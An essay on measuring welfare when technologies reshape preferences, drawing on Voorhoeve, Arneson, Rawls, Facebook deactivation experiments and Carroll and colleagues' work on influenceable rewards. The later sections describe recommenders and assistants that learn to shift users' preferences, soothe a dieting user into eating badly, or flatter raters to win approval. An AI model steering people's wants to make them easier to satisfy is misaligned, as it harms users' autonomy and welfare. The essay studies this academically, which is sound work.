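# Preference-based and capacity-based measures of welfare when technology shapes preferences

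## The measurement problem when a product changes what its users want

Welfare is how well a life goes for the person living it. A measure of welfare is a rule for judging whether a person is better or worse off, and it need not define what welfare consists in. Much of modern economics uses a rule based on wants, under which people do better the more they get of what they prefer. This rule is fairly easy to apply when circumstances change but wants stay fixed. It is harder to apply when a technology changes the wants too, because the score can then rise without anyone being better off by the standards they started with. Some philosophers look instead for a standard outside people's wants. John Rawls uses the means a person has for pursuing her aims, whatever they are, and Robin Attfield uses the human capacities she is able to exercise.

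In an invented example, a woman who reads history and plays music in her free time installs a video app that adjusts its recommendations to her tastes. Her tastes shift as she watches, and after a year she prefers short clips to books and reads little. She also sincerely rates her life higher than she did before.

The app has made the user better off by her present preferences, since she now gets a lot of what she most likes, but probably not by the preferences she had a year ago. If we ask her today whether she is better off, we judge the app by a standard it helped create.

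The circle can be expressed mathematically. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) write a user's preferences at a given time as a list of numbers *u* and an item of content as another list *x*. The value of the item to the user is the product of the two, *u·x*. A recommender can raise that number by finding a better *x*, as everyone hopes it will, or by moving *u* towards tastes that are easier to serve, for example because there is more content for them. Standard engagement metrics do not distinguish between the two. A system could overwrite a user's preferences completely and still count as performing well, provided the user stayed engaged. In experiments with simulated users, a recommender trained for long-term engagement drove their preferences towards one spot, and a recommender that looked only to the next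 click did the same to a lesser degree. According to the paper, nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence of this kind happens in practice, so it supports the logic of the video-app example but not any claim about how common such cases are.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example in which an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob values each exposure at −100 before he believes the theories and at +100 afterwards. If each exposure counts at the value Bob gives it at the time, three exposures total −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, and over any period longer than two steps the best policy is to make him a believer. If each counts at the value he gave it originally, the total is −300.

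A preference doesn't gain authority from being held earlier or later, and a user's starting preferences can be bad. The same paper describes a therapy chatbot trained to satisfy the preferences its user, Charlie, had at the outset. If Charlie starts by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will tend to encourage them, even if he would inevitably have questioned them later. Similarly, if Bob had started out believing conspiracy theories, satisfying his initial preferences would mean showing them to him indefinitely.

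### Preferences, and what it is to induce one

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective, comparative evaluation, in which someone ranks one thing above another. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman (2024) defends a stricter definition for economics, in which a preference must also be total, taking into account everything the person considers relevant to the comparison. Under this definition, "the woman prefers clips" means that she ranks an evening of clips above an evening with a book, all things considered.

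Plenty of people watch clips until midnight and wish they had read instead. Their behaviour has changed but their preferences, in the total sense, have not, so a measure based on those preferences already counts them as worse off, as most people would expect. A measure that infers preferences directly from behaviour will miss this, which is one reason many philosophers distinguish choices from preferences. The woman in the example is the harder case because she has no such regret, and nothing else in her present outlook counts against the app.

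An induced preference change is a change in what a person wants that the technology under assessment causes. Causation can be hard to establish, because a user who loses interest in history might have done so anyway. To isolate the effect of a recommender, Carroll and colleagues compare the preferences that develop under it with those that would develop if items were recommended at random, which they use as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. They propose treating such "natural" shifts as safe and flagging large departures from them for further scrutiny.

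### Teaching and friendship change wants too

Not every induced change in preference is bad. Over some years, a good music teacher can lead a child who would rather be outside to prefer practising. Friends pass on a taste for hill walking or opera. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists parental influence and social imitation among the external causes researchers have used to explain preference change, and most people would regret having grown up without either.

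Described abstractly, the music lessons look a lot like the app. In both cases, an influence changes the standard by which the person judges it, and the changed person then approves of it. Carroll and colleagues make the same observation about Bob, whose case can start to look like one of desirable influence if the story changes but the mathematics stays the same. They conclude that the formal structure of a case may sometimes not be enough to show which standard is right.

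If the teacher and the app do differ, the difference must lie in something the structure leaves out. It could be how the change came about (through reasons and practice, or by exploiting a weakness) or what sort of life the person can lead afterwards. The comparison with natural shifts measures neither, so it would flag a gifted teacher as well as a bad app. The 2022 paper concedes that its method will penalise some harmless policies.

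### Wants, beliefs, options and abilities

"She reads little now" can be true for quite different reasons, and it helps to keep them apart.

Her wants may have changed, meaning that she knows what books and clips each offer and has come to like clips more. Or her beliefs may have changed. Perhaps she now thinks that ten clips about the Thirty Years' War teach as much as a book about it. If she is wrong, her new preference rests on an error, and correcting the error might bring the old preference back. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) deny that welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, partly because false beliefs can lead even self-interested people to prefer what is worse for them.

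A technology can also change her options without changing her tastes or beliefs. Suppose the friends she played music with now spend their evenings on the same app, and the group has disbanded. She would still like to play but has nobody to play with. If she later stops wanting to, she has acquired an adaptive preference, one formed by adjusting to a restricted set of options. Finally, her abilities may have changed, so that she can no longer follow a forty-page chapter, whatever she wants or believes. *Human Flourishing and Technology Affordances* asks how technologies enable or restrict the exercise of human capacities, such as the capacities to know, create and be sociable.

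In practice, the four affect one another. A reader who loses the ability to concentrate on long chapters finds them tedious, and then stops wanting to read them. Changes in belief also commonly change preferences. The model in the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues combines everything that affects a person's evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, into a single "cognitive state". This simplifies the mathematics but doesn't help distinguish a mistaken user from one who has simply come to like other things. The distinction matters for measurement because a measure designed for one kind of loss can miss another. A measure that counts only satisfied wants will record a lost ability only if the person minds losing it or if the loss interferes with something else she wants.

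### Theory, evidence and claims of justice

People who disagree about the app may be answering different questions. One question is what welfare consists in, or what has to be true of the woman for her to be better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts the answers into views that welfare is a matter of material conditions such as food, shelter and healthcare, that it is the satisfaction of wishes, and that it is a state of mind such as happiness.

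Preferences might be evidence of welfare without constituting it, just as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever without being the fever. Hausman (2012) argues in *Preferences in Welfare Economics* that satisfying preferences does not by itself contribute to welfare, but that economists can still use preferences as evidence of welfare without committing to any theory of what it is. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* defends the opposing view that satisfying suitably informed preferences constitutes welfare.

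Hersch's *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?* lists three conditions that Hausman places on the evidential view. A person's choices count as evidence of her well-being when she has true beliefs about the feasible alternatives, is a competent judge of what is good for her, and is choosing with her own well-being in view. The woman may well know what else she could do with her evenings, and she is certainly trying to please herself. But her competence as a judge is in doubt because the app may have altered it, and nobody can check it without some prior idea of what is good for people.

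Hausman accepts that last point and relies on platitudes, such as that enjoyment contributes to well-being and illness diminishes it. These are true, but they don't settle the case of the app. She enjoys herself more, which counts in its favour, but it is about as commonplace that serious reading enriches a life, which counts against it. Hersch objects more generally that platitudes support other measures, such as life-satisfaction surveys or objective indicators like literacy, as much as they support choices. When these measures disagree, the evidential view therefore gives no reason to follow one rather than another. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, also argues that the appeal to evidence does not yet fully solve the problem.

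The woman's choices and her rating of her life both favour the app, but both plausibly depend on tastes that the app has changed. If so, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to two. Ruan (2026) raises the same worry about AI systems in general in a recent preprint, *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*. These systems recommend and persuade while they respond to people's choices, and can become very good at satisfying wants that they helped to create, so choices made under those conditions are not independent evidence of welfare.

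An induced change in preferences therefore raises a different problem for each view. Those who treat preferences as evidence of welfare have to ask whether the changed preferences are still good evidence, and can disregard them if they aren't. Hausman (2012) says in *Why Satisfy Preferences?* that there is little reason to satisfy preferences that are not good evidence of what benefits people. Those who think that satisfying preferences constitutes welfare can't disregard them on this ground, so they have to say whether the old preferences, the new ones or some improved version of either should count.

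Rawls addresses a further question, which is what people may claim from one another. His theory of justice, as restated in his lecture *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* (1981), gives everyone an equal right to an adequate scheme of basic liberties. It allows social and economic inequalities only if they are attached to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity and work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Identifying the least advantaged requires a way of comparing people, and Rawls compares them by their primary goods, which are all-purpose means such as liberties, opportunities and income. His essay *Social unity and primary goods* (1982) presents these goods as a basis for comparisons in the "special but fundamental case of political and social justice", not as a measure of how well a person's life is going.

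Rawls deliberately keeps primary goods separate from welfare in the economist's sense. The lecture gives the basic liberties absolute weight against considerations of the public good, which utilitarians and much of welfare economics define by the satisfaction of desires or preferences. Rawls applies this priority even when a policy would benefit the same people whose liberties it limits. On his view, even a large increase in satisfied wants could not make up for the loss of a basic liberty, and one can conclude this without deciding whether the person's life has gone better or worse. Rawls does not offer primary goods as a theory of the good life, so they should not be faulted for being a poor one. It is still fair to ask whether they can help in judging a product that changes what people want.

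### Three answers

According to the preference-satisfaction view, a person is better off the more she gets of what she prefers, whether her actual or idealised preferences are used. When a product changes her preferences, defenders of the view can correct them for missing information, or appeal to extended preferences, which rank combinations of a situation and the preferences one would have in it.

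Rawls compares people by their shares of primary goods: rights and liberties, opportunities and powers, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. *Artificial Persons (2026)* explains that these are good because they enable citizens to pursue the ends they have set themselves. Rawls carefully distinguishes them from anything resembling utility.

Attfield (2024), in *Flourishing and Essential Capacities*, holds that human flourishing consists partly in being able to exercise essential capacities, together with some health and some happiness. A capacity is essential if a species whose members mostly lacked it would not be recognisably human. His list includes perception, movement, reasoning, autonomy and meaningful work. To flourish, a person must be able to exercise such capacities, whether or not they are using them at the time.

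## Preference satisfaction when the preferences themselves change

In three essays published in 1990, the philosopher Richard Arneson equates a person's welfare with the satisfaction of her ideally rational, self-regarding preferences. Self-regarding preferences are the ones she has on her own behalf. They are ideally rational if she would hold them after thinking calmly and clearly for as long as she needed, with all the relevant information and no errors of reasoning.

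In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve explains the appeal of this standard before arguing against it. He considers a society whose members disagree about how to live but need a shared standard of welfare for questions of justice. Each member should be able to see that the standard covers what she wants for herself and weights those things roughly as she would. It should also avoid ranking one view of the good life above another.

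Arneson's proposal does well on both counts. It departs from a person's own view only where she is ignorant or has reasoned badly, and few people would want others to judge their welfare by their mistakes. It also lets a government compare people's welfare without deciding what is good for them. Arneson calls the good "an empty basket", which each person fills with whatever she values on reflection. A monk and a racing driver can both do well by this standard without accepting each other's idea of a good life. If the woman with the video app prefers history clips only because she wrongly believes they teach as much as books, the standard corrects for her mistake.

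### Limited and extended preferences

Voorhoeve's objection starts from the fact that people care about which preferences they have, as well as about satisfying them. Someone devoted to art hopes both to succeed as an artist and to go on loving art. A good friend enjoys her friend's company and would try to restore her affection if it began to fade.

He therefore separates two kinds of preference. A person's limited preferences rank situations on the assumption that her wants and values stay as they are. Her extended preferences rank combinations of a situation and the wants and values she would have in it. Two gourmands who enjoy the same dishes equally have identical limited preferences about food, but their extended preferences differ if only one of them would happily trade his love of fine dining for a love of music.

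Voorhoeve thinks a preference-based measure has to use extended preferences because our interest in having the preferences we want is so important. He imagines a man who is indifferent to what he values. This man could not be committed to a cause or a person in the ordinary sense, since commitment includes wanting to stay committed. Any direction his life had would be accidental. Much the same is true of someone who ranks her possible preferences only by how easy they would be to satisfy. Rawls makes a partly similar criticism of preference-based comparison.

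### Paul the artist and Paul the banker

In this example, Paul is a struggling artist who could go to business school, where he would acquire a banker's preferences, and then have a successful career in banking. Voorhoeve writes *v*ₜ(*S*, *i*, *t′*) for the value that someone with type-*t* preferences gives to being in person *i*'s position in situation *S* with type-*t′* preferences. Type A is the artist's preferences and type B the banker's.

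To get numbers, he gives the best combination a value of 1 and the worst a value of 0. For Paul as he is now, the best is to be a successful artist with an artist's preferences, and the worst is to be a struggling artist with a banker's. The values in between come from gambles. Paul is indifferent between his present life and a gamble with a 0.8 chance of the best outcome and a 0.2 chance of the worst, so his present life scores 0.8. Life as a successful banker with a banker's preferences scores only 0.3. But if Paul became that banker, through a process he did not regret, he would consider it the best life possible:

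- *v*_A(struggling artist, Paul, A) = 0.8
- *v*_A(successful banker, Paul, B) = 0.3
- *v*_B(successful banker, Paul, B) = 1

Suppose we score each life by the preferences Paul would have while living it. Business school then takes him from 0.8 to 1, so it makes him better off. This method has the advantage that the score always matches Paul's opinion, at the time, of how he is doing, but it leaves out what he thinks now about becoming a banker. Anything that helps him remain an artist, such as a cheap studio or friends who paint, counts for less than whatever would turn him into a banker, provided the banker is easier to satisfy. By the same method, the video app would score higher than the woman's reading group.

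Comparing 0.8 with 1 is also questionable because the two numbers belong to different scales, each running from the worst to the best outcome according to one set of preferences. To treat a 1 on the banker's scale as more welfare than a 0.8 on the artist's, we have to assume that the ends of the two scales represent the same levels of welfare, and we can't establish that from Paul's preferences. The measure still fails without this assumption, because the artist ranks the artist's life above the banker's, while the banker thinks no life could be better than his own.

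We could instead score everything by the artist's preferences. Banking is then worth 0.3, and business school makes Paul worse off, as he now believes. But suppose that after Paul becomes a banker, someone offers him a way to recover his old preferences. Accepting would make him better off by the artist's preferences but worse off by his own. If we keep using the artist's preferences, we judge him by values he no longer holds, however long he has been content as a banker.

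Averaging the two sets of preferences is no better. Voorhoeve considers weighting each set by how long Paul has it. If he was an artist for 30 years and a banker for 10, the weights are three quarters and one quarter, and the successful banker's life scores 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.475, a figure that neither the artist nor the banker would agree with. On this method, evening classes in art appreciation would improve the banker's welfare even if he saw no value in them. The method also gives the young artist's view of his future less weight by counting the opinions of someone he doesn't want to become. Weighting by time also means that a product that changes people early, and keeps them changed, scores better every year.

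Voorhoeve expects any compromise between earlier and later preferences to have some mixture of these faults, though he doesn't claim to have examined every possible measure. He suggests replacing preference satisfaction with a list of goods that people with different values can all recognise as important.

### Changes that do no harm to the measure

Some changes of taste don't cause this trouble. Voorhoeve imagines a hedonist, who ranks all combinations of situation and preferences by how much pleasure they give her. She plans a birthday dinner at a fish restaurant, but by her birthday she no longer likes fish and would rather have steak. Her change of taste alters her limited preferences but not her extended ones, because she has always wanted whatever dinner she would enjoy most. We can therefore compare fish and steak by how much she would enjoy each with the tastes she has on the day.

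The woman with the video app might be like this, if she read history only because it entertained her and would always have been glad to find something more entertaining. The preference-satisfaction view can then deal with her case easily, and the app has probably made her better off. But if she thought of reading as part of who she was, and would have been dismayed to learn that she would give it up, she is in Paul's position.

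This narrows the problem considerably. A music service that shifts someone from one kind of dance music to another will usually change only her limited preferences. The measure runs into difficulty when a product changes something people care about in themselves, such as whether they are religious, politically engaged or readers. An assessor can't tell from behaviour alone which kind of change has taken place, since both women stop reading.

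### Manipulation, sour grapes and a pill

Voorhoeve assumes that nobody has coerced or oppressed Paul or subverted his cognitive capacities, and that Paul hasn't adjusted to unduly limited circumstances. Voorhoeve also assumes that Paul, whether as an artist or as a banker, doesn't regard the change as good or bad in itself. These assumptions make the argument stronger because they leave us no reason to ignore either set of preferences. Contact with friends or getting older could turn an artist into a banker, and we don't usually discount people's preferences for that reason.

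Voorhoeve allows that if an app works by deceiving its users or exploiting a compulsion, this might discredit their later view of their own welfare and give us reason to go by the earlier one. This makes a manipulative product easier for a preference-based measure to assess than an innocent one, provided someone can show that the product is manipulative.

Often nobody can tell whether a technology has subverted someone's cognitive capacities. The video app selects, from millions of clips, the ones that the woman in particular will find hard to stop watching, but it doesn't give her false information or stop her from reading. Whether that subverts her capacities depends on what we think they are for and how well they should work, and we can't learn that from her preferences. Even if we decide that the app did subvert them, that shows only that her new preferences are suspect. Her old ones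 may have been poor too, or she might have outgrown them by now without the app.

The best-known discussion of preferences with a doubtful origin is Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983). The title comes from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster uses the fable against utilitarians who judge social arrangements by how far they satisfy people's wants. By their standard, a society that keeps the grapes out of the fox's reach does him no harm, even though he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them. Elster distinguishes this kind of change from deliberately training oneself to want what is available, as a Stoic might, and from learning by experience that one prefers something else. A useful sign that a preference has changed in the fox's way is that it comes back when the option does.

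The woman still has her books, but she has lost interest in them because the app offers something more immediately appealing. This is not quite a case of sour grapes, because the app adds options and restricts them only indirectly, as when her musician friends stop meeting. Even if we discounted all adaptive preferences, therefore, we would miss most of what recommender systems do to people's tastes.

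Arneson's example of a pill that changes preferences comes closer. Suppose a pill gave Paul a banker's preferences overnight. It need not cause false beliefs or damage his reasoning, so his new preferences could be just as rational and well informed as his old ones. Another pill might make him regard the life he already has, including its poverty and obscurity, as the best life possible. By the preferences he has after taking it, he would rise from 0.8 to 1, although his circumstances would not have improved.

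It matters whether Paul wants the pill. If he has thought about it carefully and would rather be contented than ambitious, he favours taking it both before and after, and the preference-satisfaction view gives no reason to object. If somebody slips it into his coffee, his earlier and later preferences conflict. The app is more like the second case, because the woman agreed to watch some videos but never considered whether to become a different kind of person.

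### Can the view be repaired?

The usual remedy for bad preferences is to idealise them. In *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare*, Roberto Fumagalli distinguishes three versions of preference satisfaction theory. One counts a person's actual preferences, and another counts the ideal preferences she would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. Fumagalli defends a moderate version, which counts the informed preferences she can form from accurate information and careful judgement. These must meet some standard of consistency (if she prefers A to B and B to C, she should prefer A to C), but they need not be perfect. The moderate version avoids a common complaint about ideal preferences, that a person's fully informed self might differ from her so much that its preferences would have little to do with her good.

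Fumagalli answers five objections to informed preferences, and two of his answers bear on the app. Critics such as Robert Sugden, who would measure people's opportunities instead, say that economists have no reliable way to work out what someone's informed preferences are. Fumagalli replies that they often do, using evidence such as hypothetical choices, factual questions that test people's understanding, and eye-tracking data on which options people noticed. Other critics say that the fact that a person would prefer something if she were well informed doesn't make it good for her. Fumagalli replies that in most cases people's informed preferences concern things that nearly every theory counts as part of their welfare, and that the cases where philosophers disagree are hard for rival theories too.

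He illustrates the first answer with an approach developed by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. On this approach, one option is unambiguously better than another for a person if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If her choices between the two vary with features of the setting that have no bearing on her welfare, it is indeterminate which is better, unless we can show that some of the choices rest on a mistake about what is on offer. The woman chose books before her year with the app and chooses clips after it, and she fully understands what each involves. If we treat that year as a feature of this kind, it is indeterminate which is better for her. This avoids a false verdict but is of little use to somebody who has to assess the app.

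Induced preference change isn't among the five objections, and Fumagalli's replies don't easily extend to it, because the preferences in Voorhoeve's argument are already idealised. Paul the artist and Paul the banker have both deliberated at length with full information, yet they disagree. A defender could reply that if they were really fully informed, they would agree, because both would see that one life is better. But that makes the quality of the life decisive, so the state can no longer claim to be neutral.

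It seems more promising to look at where preferences came from and discount those that arose through deception, compulsion or oppression. Most people do something like this when a relative leaves a cult. But it is hard to say which origins are bad without relying on a view about which results are good. A child whose father bullied her into practising the violin may grow up to love it, and it would be strange to say that playing now does nothing for her welfare. A taste for pornography or gambling can begin with simple curiosity. And even after we discard every preference with a bad history, two sets with acceptable origins may remain, as in Paul's case.

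Another suggestion is to ask people which preferences they would like to have. Before the woman installed the app, its designers might have asked her whether she minded losing her interest in books. This would be good practice, since it would catch some changes that users would have refused. It is less useful as a measure of welfare, because preferences about preferences are part of a person's extended preferences and also change. The woman is now glad to like clips, just as Paul the banker is glad not to be an artist, so she would approve of the change if we asked her today. If we used her answer from a year ago, we would again be judging her by her earlier self. Asking which preferences about preferences she would like to have would raise the same problem.

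Finally, one can reasonably accept the new preferences as genuine. A pianist who develops arthritis may turn to composing and come to love it more than she ever loved performing. She has adapted to a restriction, but it would be insulting to tell her that her satisfaction isn't real or that composing does her no good. Most people's wants have adapted in some way to their circumstances, such as where they were born or the work they could find. A theory that set all of these wants aside would have few preferences left to count.

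The pianist's case shows the limits of this reply too. Her satisfaction is real, but a measure based only on her present wants will count it and leave out the loss of her hands. The problem is more serious for technology, because if we accept whatever wants a product leaves people with, the firm that makes it can score well by changing what its customers want instead of improving its service.

### Valuations before and after a break from Facebook

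*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) bears on how far people's valuations of a product depend on having used it. It reports a randomised experiment in which some Facebook users deactivated their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Users who deactivated spent less time online, watched more television alone and saw more of their friends and family. They also knew less about the news, were less politically polarised and reported higher well-being.

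After the experiment, the treatment group used Facebook much less than the comparison group and placed a lower value on it. Economists often use such valuations to estimate consumer surplus, the benefit people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Allcott and colleagues therefore suggest that the usual methods may overstate what Facebook is worth to its users.

The study resembles a test for sour grapes, except that it removed the product instead of restoring it, but we can't tell from it exactly what changed. Some participants may have found out that they didn't miss Facebook, which is a change of belief. Others may have lost a habit, or come to want different things. If participants learned something, a defender of informed preferences can use the later valuation because it is better informed. But if their wants changed, she has two equally well-informed valuations and no obvious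 way to choose between them.

Valuations can also rise. In a 2017 field experiment with more than 1,700 participants, a week without Facebook increased the value people placed on it. They may have missed useful information or been addicted, and these explanations have opposite implications for their welfare.

Later research has tried to separate habit from considered choice. In a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song looked for two signs of addiction, habit formation and self-control problems. Temporary payments for using social media less reduced use even after the payments ended, which suggests a habit. Participants who could limit their own future screen time reduced it substantially, which suggests that they had been using social media more than they wanted to. Using an economic model of these results, the working paper *Digital Addiction* attributes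 31 per cent of social media use to self-control problems.

Idealised preferences handle this kind of case well. If close to a third of use results from a failure of self-control, a measure based on considered preferences can exclude that use from the benefits without a theory of human flourishing. The habit itself is harder to classify. The same paper found that people pay little attention to how habits form, so they may gradually acquire wants that they never chose and no longer regret once they have them.

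Evidence about mood gives only modest support to the case against social media. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* reports two large experiments conducted before the 2020 US election. People who left Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, compared with people who left for only the first of those weeks. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041 standard deviations. These effects are small, and a theorist who favors preference-based measures could reasonably say that people are entitled to want something that makes them slightly less happy.

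Valuations can also mislead when nobody's preferences have changed. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked college students to value TikTok and Instagram in experiments with real incentives. According to The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026), students valued four weeks of TikTok at an average of $55 if everyone else stayed on it. But TikTok users would have paid an average of $24 to have the whole campus deactivate, and the average rose to $43 with non-users included. Many students apparently used TikTok because others did and would have preferred a world without it. A preference-based measure can account for this if researchers also ask people how they value that world. It has no similar remedy for Paul, whose answer depends on when we ask him.

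### Systems that influence the standard they are trained on

Designers of AI systems that learn to satisfy people's preferences face Voorhoeve's problem in practice, because they have to specify which preferences count. Carroll and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on influenceable reward functions, give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. If the designers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat vegetables. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, although this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

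The standard mathematical model for training such systems is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a single reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues add to this model a set Θ of cognitive states that the person might be in. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function *R*_θ, and the system's actions can move the person from one θ to another. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. Paul's choice of career is ambiguous in this sense, assuming that the banker would want to stay a banker.

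They then compare eight objectives that a designer might give the system.

| Objective | Evaluations that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's own at each moment | It often pays to make her easier to please |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Her earlier objections carry no weight |
| Initial reward | Those she had at the start | It can lock in old values, or leave her later self miserable |
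| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the system | It gives up on improving her values beyond that path |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her own at each moment, with influence on her values forbidden | It may permit almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | Her own, one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
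| ParetoUD | All she could come to have | Inaction may be the only option that passes |

Real-time reward corresponds to scoring each of Paul's lives by the preferences he has while living it. Carroll and colleagues consider a simple case in which a person can have two reward functions and can't go back to the first after moving to the second. They prove that if the long-run average reward is higher after the change than under any policy that avoids it, a system that maximizes real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

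Initial reward corresponds to judging Paul by his artist's preferences for ever. A system with this objective may still change what people want, even though it gains nothing by making their wants easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will encourage him to write. But once Derek lives as a poet he hates it, and rates each period of that life at −10. The assistant goes on encouraging him, because it counts only the preferences he had before he knew what the life was like.

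Final reward is close to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare finished answers and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. Because the raters judge after reading, a system can get higher ratings by influencing their judgement as well as by improving its answer. Carroll and colleagues suggest this may help explain why chatbots flatter people.

The last objective in the table, ParetoUD, is meant to avoid choosing between a person's different selves. A policy counts as unambiguously desirable if it does at least as well as inaction according to every reward function she could come to have. The system picks one of these policies that can't be improved according to one reward function without getting worse according to another. This allows the system to influence her preferences, but only in ways that all of her possible selves would accept.

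This rule protects Alice and Paul, since each has an earlier self who would object. But it would also stop the music teacher, whose pupil would rather be outside. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is conservative and that some systems, such as educational assistants and therapy chatbots, are valuable because they change people for the better. They also note that their analysis assumes complete knowledge of what a person wants and how her wants would change. Even with that knowledge, her earlier and later selves would still disagree, so better data about preferences would not resolve the conflict.

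## Rawls's primary goods and how far they depend on preferences

Rawls compares people by their primary goods, such as rights, opportunities and income, rather than by their satisfaction, so he avoids the conflict between a person's earlier and later selves. Two citizens with the same primary goods are equally well placed for his purposes, even if one is miserable and the other has learned to love her situation. A product that changes only what someone wants therefore does not change her position in the comparison.

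Rawls has to explain why his list of primary goods includes rights and income but not piety and good company. His first explanation referred to what people want, and he later replaced it.

### The list and its purpose

Rawls sets out the list in his essay *Social unity and primary goods*, which Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, published with other papers on utilitarianism. It has five parts:

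- the basic liberties, including freedom of thought, liberty of conscience, freedom of association, the political liberties, and the liberty and integrity of the person;
- freedom of movement and choice of occupation, against a background of diverse opportunities;
- the powers of offices and positions of responsibility, especially in the main political and economic institutions;
- income and wealth;
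- the social bases of self-respect, meaning the features of basic institutions that people normally need if they are to have a lively sense of their own worth.

Rawls does not name privacy among the primary goods. It fits most naturally under the liberty and integrity of the person, but one could also argue that it belongs under freedom of thought, because people can't think freely while someone is watching them.

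Rawls defines the least advantaged as the people with the lowest index of primary goods over a complete life. The index is a single number that combines a person's holdings of the various goods. Citizens can, in principle, work it out from public facts, such as what the law protects and what people earn, without examining anyone's state of mind.

Rawls uses this comparison only for questions of justice about the basic structure, the way a society's main institutions fit together to assign rights and divide the benefits of cooperation. He accepts that other purposes call for other standards. For example, we choose a birthday present by what a friend would like, and a doctor considers a patient's medical needs.

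In one of Rawls's examples, one man is satisfied with milk, bread and beans, while another is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. If they have equal incomes, the second man is much less satisfied. Rawls still counts them as equally well placed, because he holds people responsible for their own tastes.

### What a rational person wants

Rawls's earlier justification for primary goods comes from section 15 of *A Theory of Justice*, published in 1971. The revised edition (Rawls, 1999) keeps the justification's main sentence, which describes primary goods as things "a rational man wants whatever else he wants".

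This rests on a theory of the good that Rawls traces to Aristotle and thinks utilitarians also accept. A person's good depends on the long-term plan of life that would be most rational for her in reasonably favourable circumstances. Such a plan arranges her activities so that she can satisfy her desires without one interfering with another. People's plans differ greatly, but Rawls assumes that more liberty, opportunity and money generally help people carry them out.

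Rawls needs this assumption because he derives his principles from an imagined agreement, the original position. The parties to it choose principles for their society without knowing their own place in it or their own aims. Someone who doesn't know whether she will be a monk or a racing driver can't choose principles to suit her way of life. But if she knows that she would rather have more primary goods than fewer, she can compare principles by the primary goods they might give her.

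The 1971 account therefore relies on preferences, though it doesn't involve counting how many of a citizen's wants are satisfied. These are the hypothetical preferences people would have if they planned their lives rationally. A man who says that liberty of conscience is no use to him may not have considered that he could change his mind about religion, and Rawls would not remove it from the list of primary goods because of his objection.

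### Economic systems that form wants

In section 41 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls writes that an economic system satisfies people's existing wants, but also shapes their future wants and influences what sort of people they become. He considers this obvious, and notes that economists as different as Alfred Marshall and Karl Marx stressed it. He concludes that a society can't choose its economic institutions on grounds of efficiency alone, because the choice involves some view of human good, even when people make it by default.

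This looks like a serious difficulty for a theory based on what people would agree to, because people guided by aims that an economic system has shaped will tend to approve of that system. Rawls needs what he calls an Archimedean point, a position outside the system from which to judge it. A perfectionist could get one from an ideal of human excellence, but Rawls thinks he can do without such an ideal. The parties in the original position don't know their particular aims, and he gives them only very general desires, chiefly for primary goods. He argues that because people with the most varied ends want these goods, the theory isn't tied to the wants that any one system produces.

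Under Rawls's principles of justice, desires that only an injustice could satisfy have no weight, and just institutions should discourage them. Such institutions should also encourage a sense of justice in the people who live under them, since they would not last without it.

Rawls contrasts this with utilitarianism. A utilitarian can also favour some patterns of wants over others, by asking which would lead to the most satisfaction. But the answer depends on present desires and their "natural continuations into the future", so a society's starting point may always affect where it ends up. Carroll and colleagues propose treating "natural" shifts in preferences as safe, which is open to the same criticism because those shifts begin from users' existing tastes.

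The argument of section 41 depends on its assumption about general desires. Rawls concedes that the theory of primary goods "depends on psychological premises and these may prove incorrect". Market societies might teach people to want more income, in which case the Archimedean point would not be independent of the social system it is meant to assess. Another system might teach people not to care about liberty.

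### What citizens need

In the preface to the revised edition, Rawls says he had originally left it unclear whether primary goods depend "solely on the natural facts of human psychology" or also on a moral conception of the person. He settled on the second view and began revising the book accordingly for its 1975 German edition. On this view, primary goods are what people need as free and equal citizens who cooperate over a complete life, and he contrasts these needs with their preferences and desires.

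Rawls's conception of the person centres on two moral powers. One is the capacity for a sense of justice, which enables people to honour fair terms of cooperation. The other is the capacity to form, revise and rationally pursue a conception of the good, a view of what is worth aiming at in life. In the 1982 essay, Rawls says that citizens' highest-order interests are in developing and exercising these powers, and that their interest in achieving their present aims ranks lower.

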